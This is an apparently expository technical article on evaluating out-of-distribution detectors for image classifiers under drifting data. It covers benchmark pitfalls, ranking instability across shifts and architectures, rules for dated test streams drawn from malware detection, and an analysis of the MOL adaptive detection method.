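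The frozen energy score had an AUROC of 41% when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and 59% when they came from Tiny ImageNet, two collections of similar small photographs. The average, 50%, is no better than guessing. When Wu and colleagues also corrupted the CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC rose to about 53%. This fits the worked example, since a corruption that lowers both ID and OOD scores leaves more of the gap between them than one that lowers only the ID scores. But corrupting the OOD images made little difference for the softmax baseline on Tiny ImageNet, where the AUROC was about 60% either way.

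Drift in ID data does not always ruin detection. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with handwritten digits rotated by 120 to 174 degrees, using letters and black-and-white photographs as OOD data. The energy score still detected the new classes well, with an average AUROC of 94%, although the classifier read only about a quarter of the rotated digits correctly. The classifier's accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from OOD detection.

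### The same detector against different OOD inputs

If the ID data and the threshold stay the same, the false-alarm rate does too. The miss rate can still change greatly when different OOD inputs arrive.

Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, tested a detector built on a large version of CLIP. ClusterMine does not need a list of ID class names. It groups the training images into clusters, assigns each image the closest word from a large vocabulary, and lets the images in each cluster vote on a name. The detector then compares a new image with those names and with the unused words. With ImageNet as the ID data, the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images gave these miss rates:

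| OOD images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 5% |
| OpenImage-O | 16% |
| ImageNet-O | 29% |
| NINCO | 30% |
| Selected textures | 33% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 38% |

The average of 25% describes none of the six sets well. If the OOD inputs changed from iNaturalist plants to ImageNet-OOD objects, the miss rate would increase about eightfold. Monitoring ID scores would not reveal the increase, because those scores would not change.

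A threshold chosen from ID data alone can miss most OOD inputs. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note that thresholds chosen to accept 95% of ID inputs gave miss rates of 60% to 96% in OpenOOD, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues later extended. They add that measuring the miss rate on a small OOD sample before deployment guarantees little, since later OOD inputs may differ from the sample.

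AUROC also depends on the OOD set. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector called ASH, which removes most of a network's weaker activations before computing the logits. With the same network and ID images, its AUROC was 95.7% on easy OOD sets and 78.2% on hard ones.

### Results on newer networks

CLIP and similar models learn from far more varied images than an ordinary ImageNet classifier does, so we might expect them to cope better with changes in appearance. They cope fairly well with some changes. When Adaloglou and colleagues replaced the ordinary ID photographs with sketches of the same classes, ClusterMine's AUROC fell by only 2 points. The AUROC of NegLabel, a rival method that starts from the true class names and picks negative labels unlike them, rose slightly, from 92.3% to 93.1%.

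Corrupted photographs caused more trouble. ClusterMine's AUROC fell from 94.6% to 88.9%, while its FPR95 nearly doubled, from 25% to 49%. Neither figure shows how a frozen detector would have performed at its old threshold. The OOD images were the same in both tests, so its miss rate would have stayed at 25%. Any harm would have appeared as false alarms, whose number Adaloglou and colleagues don't report.

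*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more severe tests, which applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at the highest of five severities, to the OOD images as well as the ID images. For MCM, a detector that applies the softmax to CLIP's similarities between an image and the ID class names, the average AUROC fell from 96.4% to 81.4% and FPR95 rose from 14% to 63%. For LoCoOp, which also learns from a few labelled ID images, the average AUROC fell from 97.1% to 84.2%.

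*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine CLIP detectors. Each lost between 3.7 and 7.3 AUROC points when covariate-shifted images were added to both the ID and OOD test sets. Detectors trained on ID examples tended to lose more, probably because they had adapted to the appearance of those examples.

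There is less evidence on self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, but it is encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of one such model, DINOv2, and compared it with a supervised network of the same architecture. The DINOv2 version did better in every OOD comparison. But these comparisons used AUROC, so they do not show whether a threshold chosen for DINOv2 would remain suitable after a shift.

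ODIN, an older detector, softens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters each input before scoring it. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the severe corruptions used by Lee and colleagues barely changed its AUROC (from 81.9% to 80.0%) or its FPR95 (from 61% to 59%). These two metrics don't show whether ODIN's scores hardly moved or the ID and OOD scores moved a long way together. In the second case, a frozen threshold could fail badly.

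### Whether rankings survive

Static tests also let two laboratories run the same detector on the same images and compare their results, which was difficult before shared benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of test sets.

A static test can also isolate semantic shift. Noda and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half, putting closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, the Dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, is OOD. As with ImageNet-OOD, the shared source keeps differences in photographic style small. In a drifting test, by contrast, a fall in AUROC might come from fog, harder new classes or both.

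Someone choosing a detector may also care less about its exact AUROC than about whether it is the best one available. If drift lowered every detector's AUROC by a similar amount, a static test would still identify the best one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Noda and colleagues report the first value in this table, and the others are calculated from published AUROCs. The 19 detectors are those that Lee and colleagues compared with their own adaptive method, DART, and the rankings exclude DART itself.

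| Source | Rankings compared | Detectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noda and colleagues | Divided ImageNet, before and after adding shifted images | 9 | 0.90 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100, clean and corrupted | 19 | 0.59 |
| Lee and colleagues | ImageNet, clean and corrupted | 19 | −0.27 |
| Noda and colleagues | Divided ImageNet and wildlife cameras | 9 | −0.43 |

The value of 0.90 is good evidence for static rankings, but it comes from favourable conditions. All nine detectors use CLIP. About half the images in the second test also appear in the first, which makes agreement more likely. The shifted images were less extreme on average than those of Lee and colleagues, who used only the most severe corruptions.

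On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues found almost the opposite. Of the 19 detectors, the best on clean images was the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts a general measure of unusualness from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC fell from 91.0% on clean images to 50.7% on corrupted ones. GradNorm, the worst on clean images at 57.3%, rose to 77.4%. Anyone who chose the top detector on clean images would have had one that did little better than guessing on corrupted images.

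Lee and colleagues suggest that information from the training set becomes misleading when the test images change. This would explain why detectors that store training features or statistics did particularly badly on corrupted ImageNet. For example, ViM, which stores the main directions of variation in the training features, fell from 87.6% to 30.3%. But the explanation is incomplete, because the order of the eight detectors that store nothing from training also changed, with a rank correlation of −0.50. On CIFAR-100, a detector that stores training features ranked first of 19 both before and after corruption.

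In the full-spectrum tests by Zhang and colleagues, the softmax baseline, SHE, GradNorm and MOS ranked in that order, from best to worst, on ordinary ImageNet images. Adding covariate-shifted in-distribution images completely reversed their order. The reversal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it involves only four detectors and their original AUROCs were within about 3 points of one another.

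The wildlife comparison changes much more than appearance. Its images come from automatic cameras, some at locations absent from the training data, and the detector must separate 91 known animal species from 90 unknown ones and from empty scenes. NegPrompt, a method that learns descriptions of what an ID class is not, ranked first of nine methods on the divided ImageNet and last on the wildlife images. On a third test, which used satellite photographs, all nine methods had AUROCs between 51% and 57%, too close to chance for the ranking to mean much.

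These results support using a static ranking to choose among similar detectors on one network when the expected shift is mild, but not carrying that ranking over to severe corruption or a new application.

Rankings also depend on the network, as Krumpl and colleagues found, and switching architectures can drastically change a detector's performance. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested ASH-S, a version of ASH, on several ImageNet classifiers. Its AUROC was 89.7% on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 22.7% on a ViT-B/16, a transformer. The energy score's AUROC fell only from 84.0% to 72.4%, so the two detectors' ranking reversed.

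The cause is how ASH-S scales activations. It keeps only the largest ones and multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of those it keeps. In the ResNet no activation is negative, so r is at least 1. For example, if the activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and ASH-S keeps the top two, r is 10/7 and the multiplier is about 4.2. Many newer networks allow negative activations. With 4, 3, −2 and −6, r is −1/7 and the multiplier is about 0.87, so a step designed to amplify the activations shrinks them. An engineer who replaces the classifier should therefore test the detector again, even if the inputs have not changed.

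### Auditing a published score

Someone who wants to rely on a published static result can work through these checks.

1. Find out whether the test included known classes with a changed appearance, and whether it counted them as ID or OOD. If it pooled them with ordinary ID images, look for a separate result. The two AUROCs and the numbers of images are enough to calculate one, as in the 47% above.

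2. Look for known classes among the OOD images. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of a popular set of scene photographs, Places, overlaps with ImageNet's classes. Places is also one of the five OOD sets that Lee and colleagues used with ImageNet, so some of the apparent misses there may be correct decisions.

3. Run a crude score on the same images, such as one based on first-layer means and standard deviations. If it does as well as the published detector, the test is no evidence that the detector recognises new classes.

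4. Read the result for each OOD set, and give most weight to the set that looks most like the foreign inputs expected in use. If none does, plan for the worst result rather than the average.

5. Check which data the authors used to choose the detector's settings. Zhang and colleagues found that some methods had been tuned on the OOD test images, which makes the results too optimistic. Their own benchmark uses separate validation images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets.

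6. Compare the network in the paper with the one in service, including its architecture and training. If they differ, measure the score again.

7. Ask for the classifier's accuracy on the same ID images, including the shifted ones. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the accepted inputs received a wrong label.

8. Ask for the false-alarm and miss rates at one threshold, chosen on ordinary ID data and then left unchanged for every other condition. These rates cannot be worked out from AUROC and FPR95.

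9. Ask for the median ID score and the median OOD score under each condition. In the worked example, those two numbers are enough to tell all five rows of the table apart.

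## Building a test stream that drifts

A test stream is a sequence of test inputs whose distribution changes in a specified order. Its builder must decide what drifts, how fast, whether old conditions return, how many inputs are OOD, how similar neighbouring inputs are and which part of the timeline to use for tuning. These decisions can matter more than the choice of detector. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful studies gave contradictory rankings of the same intrusion-detection algorithms, and attributed this to differences in how the studies ran their tests.

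### What drifts, how fast, and whether it comes back

If ID and OOD inputs drift together, a fall in AUROC could come from either drift or both. Running the same stream in four versions helps separate their effects: no drift, drift in only the ID inputs, drift in only the OOD inputs, and drift in both. The version without drift also shows whether adaptation does harm when there is nothing to adapt to.

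The speed of drift depends on both the change per step and the number of inputs per step. Rotating images by 2 degrees every 200 inputs is as fast, on average, as rotating them by 1 degree every 100 inputs. But an adaptive detector gets twice as many inputs at each angle in the first case, so a tester should report both numbers.

A series of stationary steps can approximate smooth drift. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the number of jumps needed. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the distribution travels a total distance V and no single change exceeds Δ/2, then 2V/Δ jumps, rounded up, are enough to keep the stepped stream within Δ/2 of the real one. With V = 3 and Δ = 0.5, that is 12 jumps.

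To test recurrent drift, the stream should end with the condition it started with. A frozen detector then returns to its original error rates. If an adaptive detector does worse than it did at the start, adapting to the drift has made it worse at handling the original condition.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use a fuller check for models that engineers retrain at intervals. They build a table in which row i is a model trained on all data up to period i, and column j is the period used to test it. Entries with j > i measure performance on later periods, and entries with j < i show how well the model still handles earlier ones. They set aside 30% of each period's data for testing, and if a model has trained on a period, they test it only on that 30%.

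### The OOD share

The share of OOD inputs should stay constant while other properties of the stream drift, and should vary in a separate run. Otherwise, a fall in precision may come only from a change in that share.

A realistic share of OOD inputs leaves few to measure at each step. If a step has 200 inputs and 10% are OOD, the miss rate is estimated from 20 inputs, and its standard error can reach 11 percentage points. Raising the share would give a better estimate, but it would also change what an adaptive detector learns from. It is better to keep a separate probe set. At every step, the tester applies the current conditions to this set and scores it without letting the detector learn from it. With 1,000 OOD images in the probe set, the standard error is at most 1.6 points.

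### Correlated neighbours

Neighbouring inputs can be correlated even if the distribution never changes. A camera may record equal numbers of cats and dogs over a year, but a frame that shows a dog usually follows another frame of the same dog. Many benchmarks shuffle their images, which removes this correlation.

Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, show how much the order can matter. Their method learns how often each class follows each other class, and uses this to correct a classifier's answers. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 55% probability of showing a cat and 45% of showing a dog. If the previous photograph certainly showed a dog, and the class stays the same 90% of the time, the corrected probability of a dog is

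0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 88%

Kim and colleagues added this correction to an ordinary classifier and to four existing methods for improving one. They drew images from ten classes, either at random or so that consecutive images tended to share a class. On average, the correction raised accuracy by 1.58 points on the persistent stream and lowered it by 0.15 points on the random one. As the probability that the next image shared the same class rose from 10%, which is chance with ten classes, to 98%, the gain rose from −0.25 to 6.35 points.

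In these results, the method used a safeguard that returns to the classifier's own answer when the order of the images seems uninformative. Without it, the method lost 3.92 points on the random stream and gained 12.23 at 98% persistence. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method from the same images if they ordered them differently.

These are classification results, but order would also affect an OOD detector that averages neighbouring scores. In the earlier worked example, ID scores follow N(2, 1) and OOD scores follow N(0, 1), giving an AUROC of 92%. Suppose the detector replaces each score with the average of its block of ten. If each block is entirely ID or entirely OOD and the scores within it vary independently, the AUROC rises to almost 100%. If 10% of inputs are OOD and arrive in random order, the AUROC falls to about 65%, because nine of the ten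 scores in each average belong to other inputs.

Correlation also reduces how much a tester learns from each step. Suppose that knowing the past changes the probability of any event i steps later by at most rⁱ. Zhou and colleagues show that n correlated inputs then guarantee only the precision of n/C independent ones, where

C = 1 + 4√r / (1 − √r)

With r = 0.25, C is 5, so 100 correlated inputs may be worth only 20 independent ones. The proof concerns the average gradients that a model uses to adapt, but the same argument applies to an error rate because it is also an average.

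### Where the drift comes from

| Source of drift | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations of known strength, such as rotation or fog | How errors depend on the strength and speed of a change, using the same images throughout | Whether real conditions change in this way |
| A sequence of different OOD datasets | Whether a detector copes when new kinds of foreign input arrive | The effect of ID drift or of gradual change |
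| Timestamped real data | Whether a result holds under changes that really happened | Which change caused the result, or what a faster drift would have done |

When the test stream is a sequence of datasets, the miss rate may rise only because the latest dataset is harder. Running the sequence in several orders separates the effect of a dataset's difficulty from the effect of its position.

Timestamped datasets rarely include suitable OOD inputs. The Yearbook collection, which Holzinger and Colletti use, has 37,921 portraits of American school pupils from 1905 to 2013. Its only class labels are male and female, so a tester can't hold one out as unknown. Holzinger and Colletti also use scientific abstracts with subject categories. A tester could hold out one category, but a paper may belong to several.

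### OOD detection on dated images

*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) tested OOD detection on real images in time order. Their ID data came from CLEAR100 and CLEAR10, which divide photographs into ten successive periods, and from CORe50, whose ten recording sessions have different backgrounds and lighting. The OOD images came from five captioned collections and stayed the same at every step, so only the ID data drifted.

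T-QPM is a CLIP-based detector that compares an image and its caption with the names of the ID classes and with each class's typical pattern of similarities. At every step it recomputes those patterns from current, labelled ID images and relearns two weights that combine the comparisons. Naiknaware and Sekeh compared it with DPM, an earlier CLIP detector that does not use captions. These are the FPR95 figures for CLEAR100, in per cent.

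| OOD images | T-QPM, first step | T-QPM, last step | DPM, first step | DPM, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 13.6 | 20.5 | 41.5 | 47.7 |
| Visual Genome | 12.9 | 19.5 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| Flickr30K | 5.9 | 9.1 | 23.0 | 27.3 |
| ImageNet with captions | 4.0 | 7.7 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| CC12M | 1.5 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 13.2 |

T-QPM was far better than DPM throughout, but it still got worse, even with new labelled images at every step. On CORe50, where conditions change more abruptly, its FPR95 against COCO rose from 6.1% to 11.0%, while DPM's rose from 16.5% to 26.5%.

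Naiknaware and Sekeh conclude that T-QPM decays much more slowly than DPM, but the result depends on which steps and which measure are used. On CLEAR100 against COCO, with steps numbered from 0 to 9, T-QPM's FPR95 rose by 3.1 points between steps 2 and 8, while DPM's rose by 5.2. Over all ten steps, T-QPM's FPR95 rose more than DPM's (6.9 points against 6.2) because it rose by 3.8 points in the first two steps. T-QPM's AUROC fell by 1.8 points over the same ten steps, while DPM's fell by 3.5.

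Naiknaware and Sekeh set T-QPM's threshold at step 0 and kept it fixed. They do not report the error rates at that threshold, so their test does not show how well it worked.

Some of the published figures also need checking. Between steps 2 and 8 on CLEAR100, MCM's FPR95 rises by exactly 8.2 points on each of the five OOD sets, and LoCoOp's by exactly 6.0. Such uniform increases are very unlikely if the sets were measured separately. On CORe50, every FPR95 figure is identical at steps 7 and 8. The paper is still good evidence that a detector can decay on time-stamped images, but its evidence for the exact rate is weaker.

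### Keeping the future out, and the class ratio realistic

The clearest rules for dated tests come from malware detection. This is not OOD detection, because the classifier trains on both malware and harmless apps, but malware plays a similar part as the rarer kind of input that a system should flag. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic dates and class ratios had inflated published results. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended *TESSERACT*, state three rules:

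1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use.

Kan and colleagues applied the rules to Drebin, a well-known malware classifier, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They measured F1, which combines precision with the share of malware caught and is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 was 0.85 when training and test apps came from the same mixture of dates, but 0.47 when Drebin was trained on apps from 2014 and tested only on later ones. Mixing the dates and making 90% of the apps malware raised F1 to 0.98.

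Breaking the second rule by taking harmless and malicious apps from different periods lowered F1 to 0.30, probably because the classifier had learned to tell old apps from new ones. An OOD detector could similarly separate photographs by age if its ID photographs were from 2014 and its OOD photographs from 2004. The T-QPM test is vulnerable to this problem because its ID images change over time while its OOD collections are fixed. Part of the decay may come from changes in photographic style that bring the ID images closer to the OOD collections.

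For the third rule, Kan and colleagues chose a malware share of 10% after finding several estimates between 6% and 10%. Similar estimates rarely exist for OOD inputs, so a tester should try more than one share.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled a much longer record of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained classifiers on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as an ordinary test. For LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, the results were:

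| Test period | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.59 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.47 |

Someone who monitored only false alarms would have thought that the classifier was improving.

LAMDA departs from the third rule. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but found too little malware in some years. Malware made up 51% of the apps in 2013 and 1.64% in 2024, and only 23 of the 44,663 apps in the 2025 data are malicious. If a classifier always missed 64% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless apps, its F1 would be 0.52 with the 2013 share of malware, 0.34 with that of 2024 and 0.03 with that of 2025.

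F1 fell most sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, when the malware share also fell substantially. The rising miss rate shows that there is drift, but the yearly F1 reflects both the drift and the changing malware share.

LAMDA could also supply new classes with real dates, which most dated collections lack. It includes 1,380 named malware families, 259 of which first appear in its 2019 data. A tester could treat the later families as OOD for a model that identifies malware by family.

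The rule against training on the future also applies to tuning. Kan and colleagues tuned their classifiers on the last four months of the training period. Naiknaware and Sekeh used the weights for T-QPM's training losses that did best on CLEAR100 against COCO at step 2, which is also one of their main test results. If they chose the weights for that reason, the result is too optimistic.

Information from the future can also enter before the test begins. LAMDA's list of features appears to draw on apps from every year, including years after the training period. Pretraining can introduce later data too. Holzinger and Colletti found that frozen pretrained networks lost performance more gradually than networks trained only on the timestamped data. But some of the pretrained networks, such as CLIP, were trained on web images collected after the last Yearbook portrait, so their stability may partly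 come from training on later styles.

### A complete small stream

The following design uses CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100, whose photographs have a similar origin, for OOD images. The target is new-class detection.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Length | 30 steps of 200 inputs |
| OOD share | 10%, or 20 inputs per step; repeat the test with 2% |
| OOD classes | Ten for tuning and ten others for testing, after removing any that resemble a known class, such as pickup trucks |
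| Starting threshold | Accepts 95% of 1,000 separate, clear ID images |
| Tuning period | Steps 1 to 10; blur increases until step 5, then fades |
| Held-out drift type | Haze, which nobody uses for tuning |
| Baseline | Step 11, with clear images |
| Gradual drift | Steps 12 to 21; each step mixes in another 7% of plain white |
| Constant condition | Steps 22 to 25, with 70% white |
| Recurrence | Steps 26 to 30, with clear images again |
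| What drifts | Four versions of steps 11 to 30, with haze on no images, ID images only, OOD images only, or both |
| Order | Shuffled within each step; repeat with the same images in runs of nine from one ID class, and runs of ten OOD images |
| Probe set | 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD test images, with the current haze; the detector never learns from them |
| Repetition | Ten runs with different random selections of stream images |

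The threshold set, tuning data, test stream and probe set share no images with one another. The tuning period has its own smaller probe set. After step 10, the tester fixes all settings and resets every detector to its original state. A frozen detector runs alongside the adaptive one throughout.

During the gradual drift, no pixel changes by more than 7% of its range from one step to the next, so the drift is continuous with a known ε. The return to clear images at step 26 is an abrupt drift.

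The frozen detector can also be used to check the software. Only the haze changes the probe images, so in the version without haze the detector's error rates must be identical at every step from 11 to 30. In the other versions, its rates at step 26 must equal those at step 11, and any difference in either case is a bug.

Other mistakes leave signs too:

| Mistake | Sign in the results |
|---|---|
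| Training or tuning on later data | Performance hardly falls over time, but drops sharply when the tester repeats the work using only earlier data |
| Choosing settings on the test drift | The advantage over the frozen detector shrinks or disappears when another kind of drift replaces haze |
| ID and OOD images from different sources or dates | A crude score based on brightness or texture separates them almost as well as the detector does |
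| An OOD share that changes by accident | Precision changes while the false-alarm and miss rates stay the same |
| Images left in the order of their classes | Shuffling the images within each step changes the adaptive detector's results |
| Too few OOD inputs | The miss rate jumps between steps even without drift, and the jumps differ from run to run |
| A known class among the OOD images | One supposedly foreign class accounts for an unusually large share of the misses |
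| Test images that the detector has already learned from | Error rates are lower on the probe set than on new images under the same conditions |

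## Adapting with a few samples known to be in-distribution

A frozen detector cannot adapt when valid inputs change. An alternative is to update it after deployment using known-ID samples, which are recent inputs that someone has confirmed to be in-distribution. These samples show what valid inputs look like now, and using them avoids the risk of learning from OOD inputs by mistake. Wu and colleagues described this form of the problem in 2023 as continuously adaptive OOD detection (CAOOD) and proposed a method for it called meta OOD learning (MOL).

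Before deployment, the builder has a large labelled set of ordinary ID images and unlabelled ID images from a range of shifted conditions. After deployment, the builder receives a small set of known-ID samples (100 in the experiments) from the current condition at each step. The labelled training set stays available throughout, so the system must store it. The builder has no OOD images at any stage.

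At each step, the method updates the previous model using the labelled set and the new samples. The updated model should classify valid inputs correctly and flag inputs from unknown classes, even though both have changed in appearance. The target is therefore to detect new classes, but the classifier's accuracy is also measured.

Wu and colleagues call the 100 samples unlabelled because they have no class labels, but someone still has to label all 100 as in-distribution.

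### How MOL learns to adapt

MOL splits the network into a feature extractor g, a small adapter h and a classifier c, so the logits are f(x) = c(h(g(x))). After deployment, it updates only the adapter and the classifier. The detector's score s(x) is the energy score.

Training has two nested loops. The inner loop adapts h and c to a series of shifted conditions, as would happen in deployment. The outer loop then changes g so that this adaptation works better. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network learns how to learn from a few samples.

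For condition t, the inner loop minimises

L = L_ce + L_d + λ L_ood

The first term, L_ce, is the cross-entropy on the labelled training images, which is the average of −log p(y | x), where y is the correct class of image x. An image's loss is 0.05 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 95%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. This term keeps the network accurate on the original images.

The term L_d makes the network respond to the new images, as a group, in the same way as to the original ones. It is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of points. MMD maps every point into a space with many dimensions through a function φ, then measures the distance between the two averages:

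MMD = ‖ mean of φ(a) − mean of φ(b) ‖

where a runs over the network's outputs for training images and b over its outputs for new ones. Nobody has to compute φ, because a kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two points are, gives the same result:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Suppose the model outputs 0 and 2 for two training images and 1 and 3 for two new ones, and the kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2). The average similarity within each pair, counting each point with itself, is 0.568, and the average similarity across the pairs is 0.458. MMD² is then 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.458 = 0.22. If an update moved the new outputs to 0 and 2, MMD² would be zero. MOL combines several kernels to detect differences at several scales.

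MMD compares groups of samples, so it doesn't measure whether the network classifies any single image correctly. If the network confuses two equally common classes with each other in the new condition, MMD² can still be zero. A change in the mix of classes can also raise MMD. If half the training images show dogs but 80 of the 100 new samples do, reducing L_d pushes the outputs for some dogs towards those for cats.

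The term L_ood trains the detector on virtual outliers, which are artificial points in feature space, so it needs no real OOD images. Wu and colleagues took this idea from an earlier method, VOS. They model each class as a Gaussian, as the Mahalanobis score does, but use features taken after the adapter. They then draw 1,000 points from each Gaussian and keep the least likely one as an outlier.

Virtual outliers lie close to the known classes. With 100 features, a typical point from a Gaussian lies about 10 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 1,000 such points lies only about 12 away. Training on them therefore makes the network draw a tight boundary around each class, but they cannot represent an OOD image whose features fall inside that boundary.

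With z for a virtual outlier and x for a new known-ID sample, the loss is

L_ood = mean of log(1 + exp(s(z))) + mean of log(1 + exp(−s(x)))

An outlier with a score of 3 has a loss of 3.05, while one with a score of −2 has a loss of 0.13. For known-ID samples, the loss is higher when the score is lower, so training lowers the outliers' scores and raises those of the known-ID samples. MOL adds this term only partway through training, once the class means and covariance have become reliable.

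The outer loop uses ten shifted conditions at a time, with two sets of images from each. The inner loop adapts h and c on one set, and the outer loop then tests the result on the other. Its loss is

L_meta = L_ce + L_qry + average over conditions of (L_d + λ L_ood)

where L_qry is the largest MMD² between the outputs for any two neighbouring conditions. If eight of the nine neighbouring pairs have an MMD² of 0.1 and one has 0.4, L_qry is 0.4. Reducing it stops the network's behaviour from changing suddenly between one condition and the next. The outer loop updates only the feature extractor, holding the adapter and classifier at their adapted values.

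After deployment, MOL repeats the inner updates with the 100 known-ID samples and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. In the paper's problem definition, adaptation starts from the trained model, but in the pseudocode it starts from a random adapter and classifier. Anyone who reimplements MOL should report which starting point they used.

Adaptation took 436 seconds in the test with handwritten digits, even with a very small network. If that time covers all ten steps, each took about 44 seconds.

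### The benchmarks and the comparison schemes

Wu and colleagues built three test streams, each with ten steps.

| ID data | Unlabelled shifts in training | Shifts in the test | OOD images, shifted in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotations up to 60° | Rotations from 120° to 174°, 6° apart | Letters; black-and-white photographs |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven kinds of corruption | Seven other kinds | CIFAR-100; Tiny ImageNet |
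| CIFAR-100 | Seven kinds of corruption | Seven other kinds | CIFAR-10; Tiny ImageNet |

Each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and falls back to 1, which gives nine conditions per kind and 63 for the seven test kinds. Training and testing use different kinds of corruption, which is a strength because it shows whether MOL can adapt to drift it was not trained on. But the test samples only ten of the 63 conditions, so neighbouring steps can skip several severities or change the kind of corruption. The stream is therefore not necessarily continuous as Wu and colleagues define it.

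They ran existing detectors under up to three schemes:

- Direct test: the detector trains on the labelled images and stays frozen.
- Simple adaptive: the detector trains in the same way, but updates its classifier at each step by minimising L_ce + L_d.
- Domain adaptation: the detector also trains on the unlabelled shifted images, treating them all as one target to match, and then updates its classifier at each step.

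The simple adaptive scheme gets the same 100 samples per step as MOL, but not the unlabelled shifted images during training, so part of MOL's advantage may come from the extra data. Domain adaptation does get those images, which makes it a fairer comparison in principle, but it performed badly. On the rotated digits, it lowered the energy score's AUROC from 95.1% to 70.9%.

### Results on corrupted photographs

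These are percentages for CIFAR-10, averaged over both OOD sets. The Gram detector compares correlations between features at every layer with the ranges found in training. LogitNorm trains the classifier on logit vectors of a fixed length, which reduces overconfidence.

| Detector | Scheme | AUROC | FPR95 | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Direct test | 57.1 | 93.0 | 38.5 |
| Energy | Simple adaptive | 62.9 | 90.2 | 52.9 |
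| Energy | Domain adaptation | 58.7 | 94.2 | 35.6 |
| Gram | Direct test | 60.9 | 86.1 | 38.1 |
| LogitNorm | Direct test | 59.1 | 93.6 | 43.5 |
| LogitNorm | Simple adaptive | 66.4 | 87.4 | 59.1 |
| MOL | Its own | 70.6 | 85.9 | 64.1 |

MOL beats the frozen energy score by 13.5 points of AUROC, but simple adaptation alone gains 5.8 of those points. LogitNorm with simple adaptation comes closest to MOL, trailing it by 4.2 points of AUROC and 5 points of accuracy.

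The improvement in FPR95 is much smaller. MOL is only 1.5 points better than adapted LogitNorm and 0.2 points better than frozen Gram, and it misses 86% of OOD images. In a stream of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, it would correctly flag about 14 OOD inputs and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 in-distribution inputs. Adaptation made the classifier much more useful here, but the detector remained too weak for most purposes.

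On CIFAR-100, MOL had an AUROC of 66.3%, compared with 62.7% for the next-best method, the softmax baseline with simple adaptation. Its accuracy was also higher, at 57.4% compared with 41.4%. MOL was better at detection only when the OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet. When they came from CIFAR-10, the adapted softmax baseline did slightly better, with an AUROC of 64.0% compared with 63.1%.

MOL also did not always have the lowest FPR95 when only the ID data drifted. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and five easier OOD sets, it missed 84% of OOD images on average, while the energy score with simple adaptation missed 56%, although their AUROCs were almost the same.

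### Rotated digits and the frozen detector that did better

Detection was much easier on the rotated digits, but classification was harder.

| Detector | Scheme | AUROC | FPR95 | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Direct test | 95.1 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| Energy | Simple adaptive | 93.8 | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| Gram | Direct test | 97.5 | 7.6 | 25.6 |
| LogitNorm | Simple adaptive | 96.5 | 17.1 | 31.5 |
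| MOL | Its own | 97.7 | 11.5 | 35.6 |

Wu and colleagues write that simple adaptation reduced FPR95 for all the baselines, but their table shows that it raised the energy score's FPR95 by 5.4 points. So even with 100 samples known to be ID, adaptation can make a detector worse when it improves the classifier.

Frozen Gram uses none of the known-ID samples but still has a lower FPR95 than MOL. Wu and colleagues argue that its detection results are less reliable because its accuracy is 10 points lower.

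That reply is weak for new-class detection, where the detector's decision does not depend on which digit the classifier predicts. A system could use the frozen network with Gram to detect OOD inputs and a second network, adapted by MOL, to classify the digits. It would have an FPR95 of 7.6% and an accuracy of 35.6%, but it would need to run two networks.

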